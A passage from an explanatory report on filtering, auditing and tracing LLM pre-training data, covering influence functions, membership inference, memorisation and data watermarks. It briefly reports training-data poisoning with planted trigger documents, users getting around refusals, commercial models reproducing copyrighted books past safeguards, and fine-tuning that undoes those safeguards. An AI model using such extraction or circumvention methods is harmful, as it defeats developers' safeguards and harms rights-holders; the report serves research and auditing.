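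This result doesn't show that developers need to add toxic text to a corpus. Ordinary web corpora still contain some toxic pages after filtering, as described above, and those may be enough. Toxicity under steering also began to rise again once the share of 4chan data passed 10%, and the best share for a larger model is unknown.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic text made a model less likely to write toxic text but also worse at recognising it, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to use the model to moderate a forum. The study also found that filtering for quality unexpectedly made the model more likely to write toxic text.

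### Whom filters remove

Filters can also change which people a corpus mentions. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. It grouped the people by gender and by Western or postcolonial background. The table gives the percentage of mentions that four of the filters removed.

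| Filter | Western men | Postcolonial men | Western women | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive and sexual words | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Quality: resembles Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality: resembles pages popular on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Filters for harmful content removed women more often than men, partly because they target sexual content, and pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women removed. The evidence about origin is less consistent. The word list, for example, removed a larger share of Western people than of postcolonial people of the same gender.

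By these figures, the word list had little effect on the whole corpus, lowering women's share of all mentions from about 21.5% to 21.2%, whereas the Reddit-based quality filter raised it to 24.7%. But the study covers only people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, so it could not measure the effect on text by or about people who are not well known. The word list may also remove innocent pages about sexual health or minority groups, because they can contain the same words as abusive ones.

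Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that the filters differed in what they flagged as harmful. Another common tool flagged only 36% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. Quality filters were a poor substitute for either. The Wikipedia-based one removed 15% of sentences but left about nine in ten of those that the other filters flagged as harmful.

Someone has to decide what content is unwanted, and a government or company could use the same tools to suppress facts it dislikes. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, points out that filtering a public dataset can influence other developers' models without their knowledge.

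Some researchers therefore want models to learn hazardous material with safeguards. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes marking it in the training data so that the model can learn the science and still recognise what to refuse. Another method confines the knowledge to a small group of parameters, which the developer can delete from the public version and keep in a version for trusted users. Marking leaves the knowledge in the model, where a user who gets around the refusals can reach it, a weakness that Chen and colleagues raise about similar methods.

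### Whether quality filtering reduces hallucination

A quality filter scores a page mainly on how it reads, so filtering may not make a model more truthful. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 sentences about cracking knuckles wrongly said that it causes arthritis. If a filter removes half of the true sentences and half of the false ones, the false share stays at 80% and the model still learns the myth. If the filter instead favours medical reference pages and leaves 15 true sentences and 10 false ones, the true answer becomes more likely than the false one. The same filter might delete the only page that gives the dose of a rare drug, much as Yandex's filters, described earlier, removed some useful factual pages.

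Controlled comparisons of filtered and unfiltered corpora mostly do not measure factual accuracy. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained Gemma 3 models of several sizes on 172 billion tokens, chosen either at random or by a quality filter. The filtered data gave better results on eight common tests, none of which measured hallucination. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), the unfiltered web data beat every filtered version once the model was large enough and trained for long enough. That comparison used the loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, whether or not the text is true.

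No one seems to have pre-trained matching models on filtered and unfiltered text and published a comparison of how often they state falsehoods. Cost is probably one reason. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on pre-training data as expensive, slow and prone to error, and the computing contract for *Deep Ignorance* alone came to $476,000. Until someone publishes such a comparison, a developer's statement that it filters for quality is weak evidence that its model hallucinates less.

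### What developers say about their filters

Developers of current models usually mention filtering but give few details. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is typical. Beam's developer removed duplicates and near-duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pre-training corpus. The report does not state how much data the safety filtering removed or how it affected the model, and it leaves filters designed for particular harms to future versions.

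In 2025, EleutherAI also complained that developers had not described how they filtered their data, how much they removed, or what difference it made. One was OpenAI, which had reported filtering the data for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tended to include less information about filtering than those from a few years earlier.

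Some developers of biological models are more specific about what they leave out. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the open version of the protein model ESM3 was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Other researchers have since strengthened some of Evo 2's hazardous abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. Nobody has published a version of Evo 2 trained without the filter, so it is unclear how much protection the filter provided.

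## Investigating the data when the corpus is available

When a model gives a wrong or harmful answer, its developer can investigate whether the training data contributed and which documents were responsible. An organisation that fine-tunes a model can examine the examples it added, but usually not the far larger corpus behind the base model. Everyone else needs a fully open model, which comes with its training data as well as its parameters. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications, that tracing knowledge from a model's parameters to its sources requires access to both.

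### Models with public training data

Fully open models are rare, and most models called "open" are only open-weight. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by a widely used definition of open source.

The best-known exception is the Olmo family from Ai2, a nonprofit research institute. In November 2025, Ai2's *Olmo 3* announced models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, along with the data, code and checkpoints from every stage of training. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry confirms that the base model's training data is public, including a main dataset of about 5.5 trillion tokens. In March 2026, Ai2 released Olmo Hybrid, a fully open successor with 7 billion parameters.

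The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* comes in two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and includes its training data. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* that the model was downloaded more than four million times in its first year but has weaknesses on key tasks.

A release can also include only part of the training data. According to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026), the OpenEuroLLM consortium published Prelude, a 9-billion-parameter base model, on 2 December 2026. It released the data for the main phase of training but was still preparing the data for the final phase. Until the final-phase data is released, an investigator who finds nothing relevant to a behaviour in the main corpus cannot rule out that the model learned it in the final phase.

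### Searching trillions of tokens for exact words

The simplest investigation is to search the corpus for the words of a suspicious answer. Reading trillions of tokens for every search would take far too long, so *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) introduces a search engine that indexes the text in advance. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For the seven-word text "take one tablet then take one capsule", the list looks like this.

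| Starting position | Text from that position |
|---|---|
| 7 | capsule |
| 6 | one capsule |
| 2 | one tablet then take one capsule |
| 3 | tablet then take one capsule |
| 5 | take one capsule |
| 1 | take one tablet then take one capsule |
| 4 | then take one capsule |

The two occurrences of "take one" are next to each other in the list. To count a phrase, the program only has to find the first and last entries that begin with it. It checks the middle entry, discards the half of the list that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. Searching a list of a trillion entries takes about 40 such steps. The computer stores only the positions and one copy of the text, not the right-hand column.

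The index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its position. For RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index was about 10 terabytes, and one large machine built it in about two days. Counting a phrase took less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase was.

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this engine to compare a whole answer from OLMo 2 with the model's full training data, which has 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The program finds the longest passages of the answer that appear word for word in the data. Most are unremarkable, so it multiplies together the relative frequencies of the tokens in each passage and keeps the passages with the lowest results, which tend to be long or to contain unusual words. It keeps up to 23 passages for an answer of 458 tokens, the average length in the paper's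 test.

For each passage, the program retrieves up to ten documents. It merges overlapping passages and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer, using a standard method called BM25. The search averaged 4.46 seconds per answer. For web documents, the user can often see the original address, which restores some of the provenance that training discards. In one example, the program linked the statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair to web pages that the user could open and judge.

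The documents are often only loosely related to the answer. On average, GPT-4o rated the first document 1.82 out of 3 for relevance, and the first five 1.50. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as the cause of an answer, or as evidence that the answer is true. For example, if a model claims that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, an exact search could match its words to a page that says "It is a myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis".

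The lack of a match is also weak evidence, because a model can learn a fact from one wording and state it in another. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this on code with changed variable names. It reports that OLMoTrace did well on fragments of 7 tokens, but much worse than a competing method on fragments longer than 15. Each changed name broke the match into short pieces that many other programs also contained.

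### Estimating a document's influence

To show that a document caused an answer, a researcher could remove it, train the model again and see whether the answer changed. Nobody can do this for each of billions of documents. Training-data attribution tries to estimate the result from a single trained model, most often with an influence function:

influence of *d* on *a* = ∇L(*a*)ᵀ · *H*⁻¹ · ∇L(*d*)

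- *d* = a training document, and *a* = the model's answer to a question
- L = the penalty from pre-training, which is low when the model gives a text a high probability
- ∇L = the gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives how fast the penalty changes as that parameter changes
- *H* = the Hessian, a table of how sharply the average penalty over the whole corpus curves as the parameters change. *H*⁻¹ is its inverse.
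- ᵀ = an instruction to multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results, after *H*⁻¹ has adjusted one of them

A high score means that giving the document less weight in training would make the answer less likely. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradient is (2, 1) for the answer, (2, 0) for document A and (0, 2) for document B. Without the Hessian, A scores 2 × 2 = 4 and B scores 1 × 2 = 2. If the curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, dividing by the curvature lowers A's score to 4/4 = 1 and leaves B's at 2. A's gradient overlaps more with the answer's, but the rest of the corpus constrains the first parameter more tightly, so removing A would change the answer less than removing B would.

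For a model with 8 billion parameters, the full Hessian would have 64 quintillion entries (8 billion squared), far too many to store or invert. Each document's gradient has 8 billion entries.

The formula also has theoretical weaknesses. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that it assumes training has reached a minimum of the penalty, which is rarely true of large models. It can also miss the effect of a group of documents. If forty sites have copied the same wrong dose, removing any one copy may barely change the model's answer, even though the forty copies together explain it.

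### Influence at the scale of pre-training

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) made the calculation practical for a model with 8 billion parameters and a web corpus of 160 billion tokens. Its method, TrackStar, compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers, each a random combination of the original values, and approximates the Hessian from the gradients. It then scales all the gradients to the same length, because long, irrelevant passages otherwise dominate the results. It also gives less weight to patterns that all the test questions share, such as the phrase "is located in the following country".

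The compressed gradients for the corpus's 365 million passages took up 87 terabytes. An infini-gram index of the same text, at 7 bytes per token, would take up about 1 terabyte.

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with two ordinary search methods on about 5,400 facts. They checked how often each method's top ten passages included at least one that stated the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.

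| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten, % | Average rise in the answer's probability, points |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 84.5 | 0.83 |
| Gecko (similar meaning) | 82.6 | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5 | 2.11 |

The search methods were better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more effect on the model. The influence test somewhat favours TrackStar, because one small training step on a passage changes an answer's probability roughly in proportion to how well the passage's gradient matches the answer's, which is close to what TrackStar measures. The test also measures the effect of adding a passage at the end of training, not of leaving it out from the start.

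Many of the influential passages shared only a name with the question. For example, the most influential passage for the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have learned to associate the name with Ethiopia and guessed the capital. As models grew and trained for longer, the influential passages more closely matched those that stated the fact, so the mismatch may be smaller in current models.

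TrackStar found passages supporting the model's answer for only 28.5% of the 1,592 questions the model got wrong, and many of those answers were acceptable alternatives, such as calling the comedian Ricky Gervais an actor. Far more of the influential passages matched only part of the question than supported the answer. Most of the errors therefore look like guesses from partial information rather than false statements copied from the corpus, although a supporting passage could have ranked below the top ten.

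### Testing the estimates

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions by training small models twice on Wikipedia, with and without the sentences about certain facts. They removed sentences that named both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and, for less common names, sentences that mentioned only one. Of about 660 facts that the model trained on the full text got right, the model trained without those sentences still got all but 261 right. The filter probably missed some sentences, and the models only had to choose from a list of possible answers, but the result shows how hard it is to tie a fact to particular documents.

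The researchers then looked at the ten most influential sentences for each fact that depended on the removed text. Only 19% named both halves of the fact, and 66% named just one. Sentences that mention France are much more common than those that mention both France and Paris, so the model may learn from them which answers are likely in general. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a similar result from Ruis and colleagues, who studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

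Some of the gap comes from flaws in the methods. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. They knew which documents taught each fact, so they could measure what share of those documents a method ranked at the top. With one document per fact, TRAK, an established method, found about 90% of the documents. With fifty per fact, it found less than 10%. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding decoys that were worded like the question but contained none of the tested facts reduced TRAK's score almost to zero.

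Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the few words that state the fact. Standard methods average over the whole document, so these words count for little. They count for even less once the model has learned them:

∇(−log *p*) = (1 − *p*) · ∇(−log[*p*/(1 − *p*)])

Here *p* is the probability the model gives a token. If the model has learned a fact so well that *p* is 0.99, the factor 1 − *p* shrinks the token's gradient to a hundredth of the value on the right. A document can therefore appear to have no influence because the model has learned it well.

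The researchers used the gradient on the right instead and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. On one set of fifty facts with decoys, a simple method had found 1% of the correct documents. Counting only the top tokens raised this to 30%, changing only the gradient raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. Improvements across methods and datasets ranged from 35 to 72 percentage points. The experiments used fine-tuning, and nobody seems to have shown gains of this size on a full pre-training corpus.

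Even a good estimate of influence may not predict what happens when a developer changes the data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing documents or changing their weight. A developer who wants to correct a model should treat the highest-ranked documents as candidates and test the effect of removing them.

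### Finding the document that supports an answer

An investigator may only need to find the document that contains the information in an answer, whether or not it influenced the answer most. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tested how well this document can be found in cases where the correct one is already known. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about invented people, places and things, then further trained nine open-weight models on those articles. The models could not have learned about the invented subjects elsewhere.

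For each article, the researchers also wrote decoys, which kept the subject, the style and much of the wording but removed or changed the facts needed to answer the test questions. A method based only on text similarity is likely to rank a decoy highly. Paraphrases that kept the facts counted as correct sources.

Their best method was a small neural network that they trained to match answers with the documents supporting them and to reject decoys. They tested it on articles left out of its training. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a correct source was among the top ten documents. It also shows this percentage for the best of eleven ordinary search methods, chosen separately for each model and type of question.

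| Type of question | Best search method | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| Many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Part of a role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 52.2 |

Even the trained network missed the source for nearly a quarter of plain questions and more than four-fifths of indirect ones. A real corpus would be harder to search, since it has billions of documents instead of a few thousand articles and their variants. The network also learned from thousands of answers whose sources the researchers already knew, and an ordinary corpus does not come with such examples. Li and colleagues present the method as a way to give a human auditor a short list of documents to read, and caution that a high rank does not prove that a document caused the answer.

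### Auditing a corpus by sampling

The methods above start from a particular answer. Someone who wants to know the general condition of a corpus can instead read a random sample of its documents. If a share *p* of the documents is bad, the chance that *n* random documents are all good is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

If a sample of *n* documents contains no bad ones, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the bad share is below about 3/*n*. For 3,000 clean documents, the limit is 0.1%, which would be 3.2 million of the 3.2 billion documents behind OLMo 2.

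The same formula gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad document. The reading times are based on one minute per document and 2,000 working hours a year.

| Bad documents in the corpus | Sample needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 2.5 years |
| 250 in a billion | 12 million | 100 years |

The last row uses the number of planted documents that taught models a trigger in the poisoning experiments described earlier. A sample of 12 million documents would contain about three of the planted ones on average. Automatic screening would save most of the reading, but if the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless documents, the auditor would have to find those three among some 120,000 false alarms.

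The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises every bad document. In a test described earlier, GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages. If the reader catches the same share of bad documents, the limit for 3,000 apparently clean documents rises from 0.1% to about 0.13%. The problem is worse for factual errors. A reader without medical training might accept a wrong dose every time, and a larger sample would not correct for that.

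Sampling works well for common problems. If 40 of 1,000 sampled documents are toxic, the share in the corpus is probably between about 2.8% and 5.2%, however large the corpus is. A developer can use such estimates to compare two corpora or to check whether a filter has worked.

Sampling each source and training stage separately also helps. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a middle stage of training on 100 billion tokens, chosen to improve particular abilities. These tokens are less than 2% of the total, so a random sample of the whole corpus could include very few of them.

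### What targeted search adds

An auditor who suspects a particular problem can search for it instead of waiting for it to turn up in a sample. For example, a corpus of a billion documents might include 2,000 false articles about vaccines. An auditor reading at random would need about 1.5 million documents for a 95% chance of finding one. If a keyword search narrows the corpus to 100,000 documents about vaccines, 2% of those are false, and a random sample of about 150 gives the same chance.

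Keyword searches miss documents that express the same idea in other words. Kusuma and colleagues therefore used two kinds of search to check whether the answers to trivia questions were in Pythia's training data. They first retrieved documents that contained both the important names in the question and the correct answer, and had a language model read up to 100 of them. If none contained the information needed, they had the model read the ten passages closest in meaning to the question. They kept this second search as a fallback because it took about ten times as long.

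An investigator can use the same approach on a false answer, searching for documents on the subject and counting how many support the false answer and how many support the true one. If nearly all support the false one, the developer needs to correct or remove them. If most support the true one, removing a few false pages may change little, and the cause may be a misleading association or a problem in post-training. If hardly any documents cover the subject, the developer needs to add a reliable source.

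Targeted search depends on knowing what to look for. It can find every copy of a known false claim's wording, but not a planted trigger phrase that nobody suspects. It also can't show that the documents it finds caused the model's answer. Testing that requires training the model again without those documents and checking whether the answer changes. This is usually too expensive for a large pre-training corpus, but an organisation that fine-tuned a model on a few thousand examples can often afford to repeat the fine-tuning.

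## Investigating the data when only the model is available

Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders usually have only the model to investigate. They can sometimes establish that the model was trained on a particular text, because training on a text makes the model assign it a higher probability. The strength of the evidence depends on the method and the kind of access the investigator has.

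### Access through an API and access to the weights

An application programming interface (API) lets a program send text to a model on the developer's computers and receive a reply. Some APIs also return token probabilities, but many return only text. The developer can filter the replies. It can also change or withdraw the model at any time, which makes results hard to repeat.

An open-weight model gives an investigator much more to work with. Anyone who has downloaded its parameters, also called weights, can calculate the probability it gives to any text, including text it would never write in a conversation. They can also train it further, and others can check the result on an identical copy.

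### Asking the model

A model's answers about what it trained on are unreliable because it has no list of its training documents to consult. When asked whether it trained on a novel, it may answer yes because it learned about the novel from reviews, or no because post-training taught it a standard reply. Grok 4's wrong knowledge cutoff, mentioned earlier, is one example.

A model can correctly answer questions about its training data if its developer published a description of the data and that description entered the training corpus or the system prompt. The description itself is then a better source than the model's answer.

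### Membership inference

Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to test whether a given text was in its training data. In the simplest version, the loss-based test, the investigator calculates the model's average loss (the penalty used in pre-training) per token of the text and concludes that the model trained on the text if this average is below a threshold.

The loss-based test can mistake text that is easy to predict for text the model trained on. A standard copyright notice has a low penalty whether or not that particular copy was in the training data. The reference-model test corrects for this by subtracting the model's penalty from that of a similar model that did not train on the text. Suppose the notice has a penalty of 0.40 in both models, while a paragraph from a research paper has 2.90 in the model under investigation and 2.95 in the reference model. The loss-based test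 picks the notice because its penalty is lower, but the reference-model test picks the paragraph because the difference between the models is 0.05 for the paragraph and zero for the notice.

Two figures describe how well such a test works at a given threshold. The true positive rate is the share of training texts that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other texts that it flags. Suppose an investigator tests 10,000 documents, of which the model trained on 1,000, with a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%. The test would flag about 50 documents that the model trained on and 90 that it did not.

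- Correct flags: 5% of 1,000 = 50
- False flags: 1% of 9,000 = 90

Only 36% of the 140 flagged documents were in the training data, and the test missed 950 others that were. If the model had trained on only 100 of the 10,000 documents, the same test would correctly flag 5 documents and wrongly flag 99.

Researchers also report the AUC, the chance that a test gives a higher score to a random text from the training data than to a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. A test can have a fairly high AUC even if it identifies very few training texts at a low false positive rate.

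### Why early results looked better than they were

Several early studies reported an AUC of about 0.8 on large language models. They typically compared text from before a model's cutoff with text from after it, such as Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and after 2023. The two groups differ in subject and wording, so a test can separate them without detecting whether the model was trained on them. Debeshee Das and colleagues later showed that simple classifiers with no access to the model did better on such comparisons than the published tests.

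Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) evaluated the tests in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, using models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters trained on The Pile. Most results were barely better than guessing. They attributed this to the models having passed over a very large corpus only a few times, so that each text had little effect. They also pointed to the blurred boundary between texts inside and outside the corpus, which may share many phrases.

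Those tests were fairly weak, because the strongest ones require many reference models. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) therefore trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and generally used 128 for each test. When models were trained for one pass over the amount of data usually recommended for their size, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

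Newer tests have not much changed this. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 tests on the fully open OLMo 2 models, using texts matched for wording and, where possible, for quality and date. The best average AUC was 0.68. Two tests reached it, including one of the simplest, which compares the model's penalty with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other data. Deliberately mismatching the two groups of texts changed the AUC of some tests by as much as 0.42, so the date problem would affect these methods too.

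### One document and many documents

The clearest measurement so far comes from a randomised experiment. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late stage of OLMo 2 1B's training, on 50 billion tokens, and replaced a small part of the data with documents of their own. They had matched documents in 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, and chose one from each pair for training by coin flip. The reference model came from Ai2's original run, which used the same data in the same order apart from the replacements.

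Training on a new document once raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average. The effect was real, since the document used in training gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, but it varied too much to identify single documents. At a false positive rate of 1%, the reference-model test caught only 3.8% of the documents used in training.

At the same false positive rate, the test caught far more of the scientific papers that were repeated: 6% with one copy, 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. The figures for repeated papers are rough because each comes from only about 100 pairs. Short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange were also much easier to identify. With a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 52% of them after a single exposure.

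An investigator with many documents can average out the variation. The average difference within a pair was 0.71 standard deviations. Averaging *n* pairs multiplies this by √*n*, so 13 pairs give 0.71 × √13 ≈ 2.6, enough for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, had already argued that membership inference works on large language models only when it combines many documents. The table shows how Banaei and colleagues' results depended on the reference model.

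| Reference model | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None (loss-based test) | 0.519 | – |
| Published copy from before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Run with the same original data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Identical run without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |

An outsider will rarely have a reference model as good as the last two, because training one requires the developer's data and method. Suitable comparison documents are just as important. Most of the inserted text came from scientific papers, and training on it also raised the probability the model assigned to papers it had never seen. This increase was larger than the extra increase from training on a particular paper. When the researchers compared 13 such unseen papers with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly indicated in more than 99.9% of trials that the model had trained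 on the papers. Adding more documents does not remove this error.

The evidence was still visible after the official post-training, with about 89% of the average effect remaining. However, the experiment covers only one small model and one stage of its training.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that ordinary membership inference can't serve as proof in a dispute, such as a copyright case. To find the false positive rate, the accuser would need to know how the same model would behave if it hadn't been trained on the text, and nobody outside the company can train that model. Estimating the rate from newer documents works poorly because of the date problem. Comparing a published article with its unpublished drafts is also unsuitable, because other people quote the published version, and a model can learn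 its wording from them without training on the article itself.

### What memorised text proves

A model's ability to reproduce a text at length is much stronger evidence that the text was in its training data. Even if a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, it will produce the whole passage only 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%, of the time. A model is therefore extremely unlikely to reproduce a long, distinctive passage word for word unless it has memorised the passage, and it can memorise only what was in its training data.

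*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation of 200 books in 14 models. The table shows results for two of the books and three of the models. Each figure is the percentage of a book that lies in 50-token passages the model would reproduce exactly at least once in 100 attempts, given the text just before the passage. All three models were trained on Books3, a collection of pirated books that includes both titles.

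| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9 | 0.4 |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5 | 0.3 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Memorisation can therefore show that a text was in the corpus, but a lack of memorisation does not show that the text was missing. Models of similar size also differed in how much they had memorised. With a lower threshold of once in 1,000 attempts, the memorised share of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B.

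The researchers checked for false alarms by testing the Llama models on books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. They also tested Phi-4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books. It could reproduce a few passages from one book, but these were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible, that appear all over the web. A short match therefore proves only that those words appeared somewhere in the model's training data, which may not have included the book itself.

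Commercial models can also reproduce long texts, despite safeguards meant to prevent it. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, counting only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. The table shows the results for the same Harry Potter book.

| Model | Share of the book recovered, % | Longest passage, words |
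|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8 | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3 | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 821 |

The settings differed between models, so these figures cannot be used to rank the models by how much they have memorised. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so its result may reflect its refusals more than its memorisation. Most attempts with other books recovered 10% or less, and a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' cutoffs, produced no match.

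Further training can make a model reproduce text that it normally doesn't. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 81 copyrighted books. Without further training, GPT-4o reproduced an average of about 7% of a book, and never more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning on other books, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of some test books. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect, which suggests that the text came from the original training.

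The 85–90% figure includes any match of five or more words, pooled over many attempts, and most of the matched text was in runs of fewer than ten words. The longer passages are more convincing evidence, and GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in passages of more than 50 words. When Liu and colleagues searched two large web collections for the recovered passages, they found only about 10% of those longer than 150 words. Nearly all the test books were in known pirate libraries, so the models probably trained on complete copies, though this evidence is circumstantial.

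Most training text is never memorised to this degree. Hayes and colleagues tested whether they could identify texts that had been in the training data. Of the 1,000 texts that their test flagged most strongly, 713 had been, compared with about 500 expected by chance. They estimated that reproducing even the easiest of the 713 would take more than 230,000 attempts.

### Marker texts

A data owner who plans ahead can get sound statistical evidence that a model was trained on their documents, without relying on memorised passages. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) proposes adding a random string of characters to many documents before publishing them. The owner later compares the model's loss on that string with its loss on other strings generated the same way.

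The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to reject, is that the model was not trained on the marked collection. In that case, the chosen string is one random string among many, and with 999 alternatives it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest penalty. More generally, if the owner picks one of *N* possible strings at random, a string the model was not trained on has one of the *k* lowest penalties with a probability of at most *k*/*N*. The owner knows this false positive rate exactly, without a reference model or any knowledge of the rest of the corpus.

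The marker has to appear many times. Wei and colleagues tested detection on BLOOM, whose training data happened to contain long random-looking codes, and could reliably detect those that occurred at least 90 times. A developer's filters may also remove strange strings. Wei and colleagues tried a less visible marker, which replaces some letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, but these markers became weaker when several owners used them at once.

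These tests need token probabilities, which many APIs do not provide. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) offers an alternative that uses invented facts. For example, an owner could add passages about an imaginary festival and choose its host town at random. The null hypothesis is again that the model has not seen the passages, so its answers should not favor the chosen town over the alternatives. The owner can test this by asking the model questions. The passages also look like ordinary text, which makes them more likely to survive filtering. However, the owner has to publish false statements, which a model may then repeat to its users.

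### Whether one model derives from another

A company may offer a model without saying that it is a fine-tuned version of someone else's. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) test for this using the order of the original model's training data. Models memorize recent examples better than earlier ones, so a model and the versions fine-tuned from it tend to give slightly higher probabilities to examples from late in the original training.

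The null hypothesis is that the second model is independent of the first model's training run. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an independent model's probabilities should not correlate with the order of the first model's training data, even if both models trained on the same documents. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, the p-value, which is the chance that an independent model would show a correlation at least as strong, was about 1 in 100 million or lower.

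The researchers can also test text alone, such as the posts of a suspected bot. One method needs several hundred thousand tokens, while another needs only a few hundred but requires repeating the last part of the original training several times with the data in a different order.

These tests require the original training order, which usually only the developer knows unless the model is fully open. A positive result could help an organisation with a model of unknown origin. If the model derives from OLMo, for example, the organisation can search OLMo's public corpus with the methods in the previous section, although the data used for later fine-tuning would still be unknown.

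### Questions these tests cannot answer

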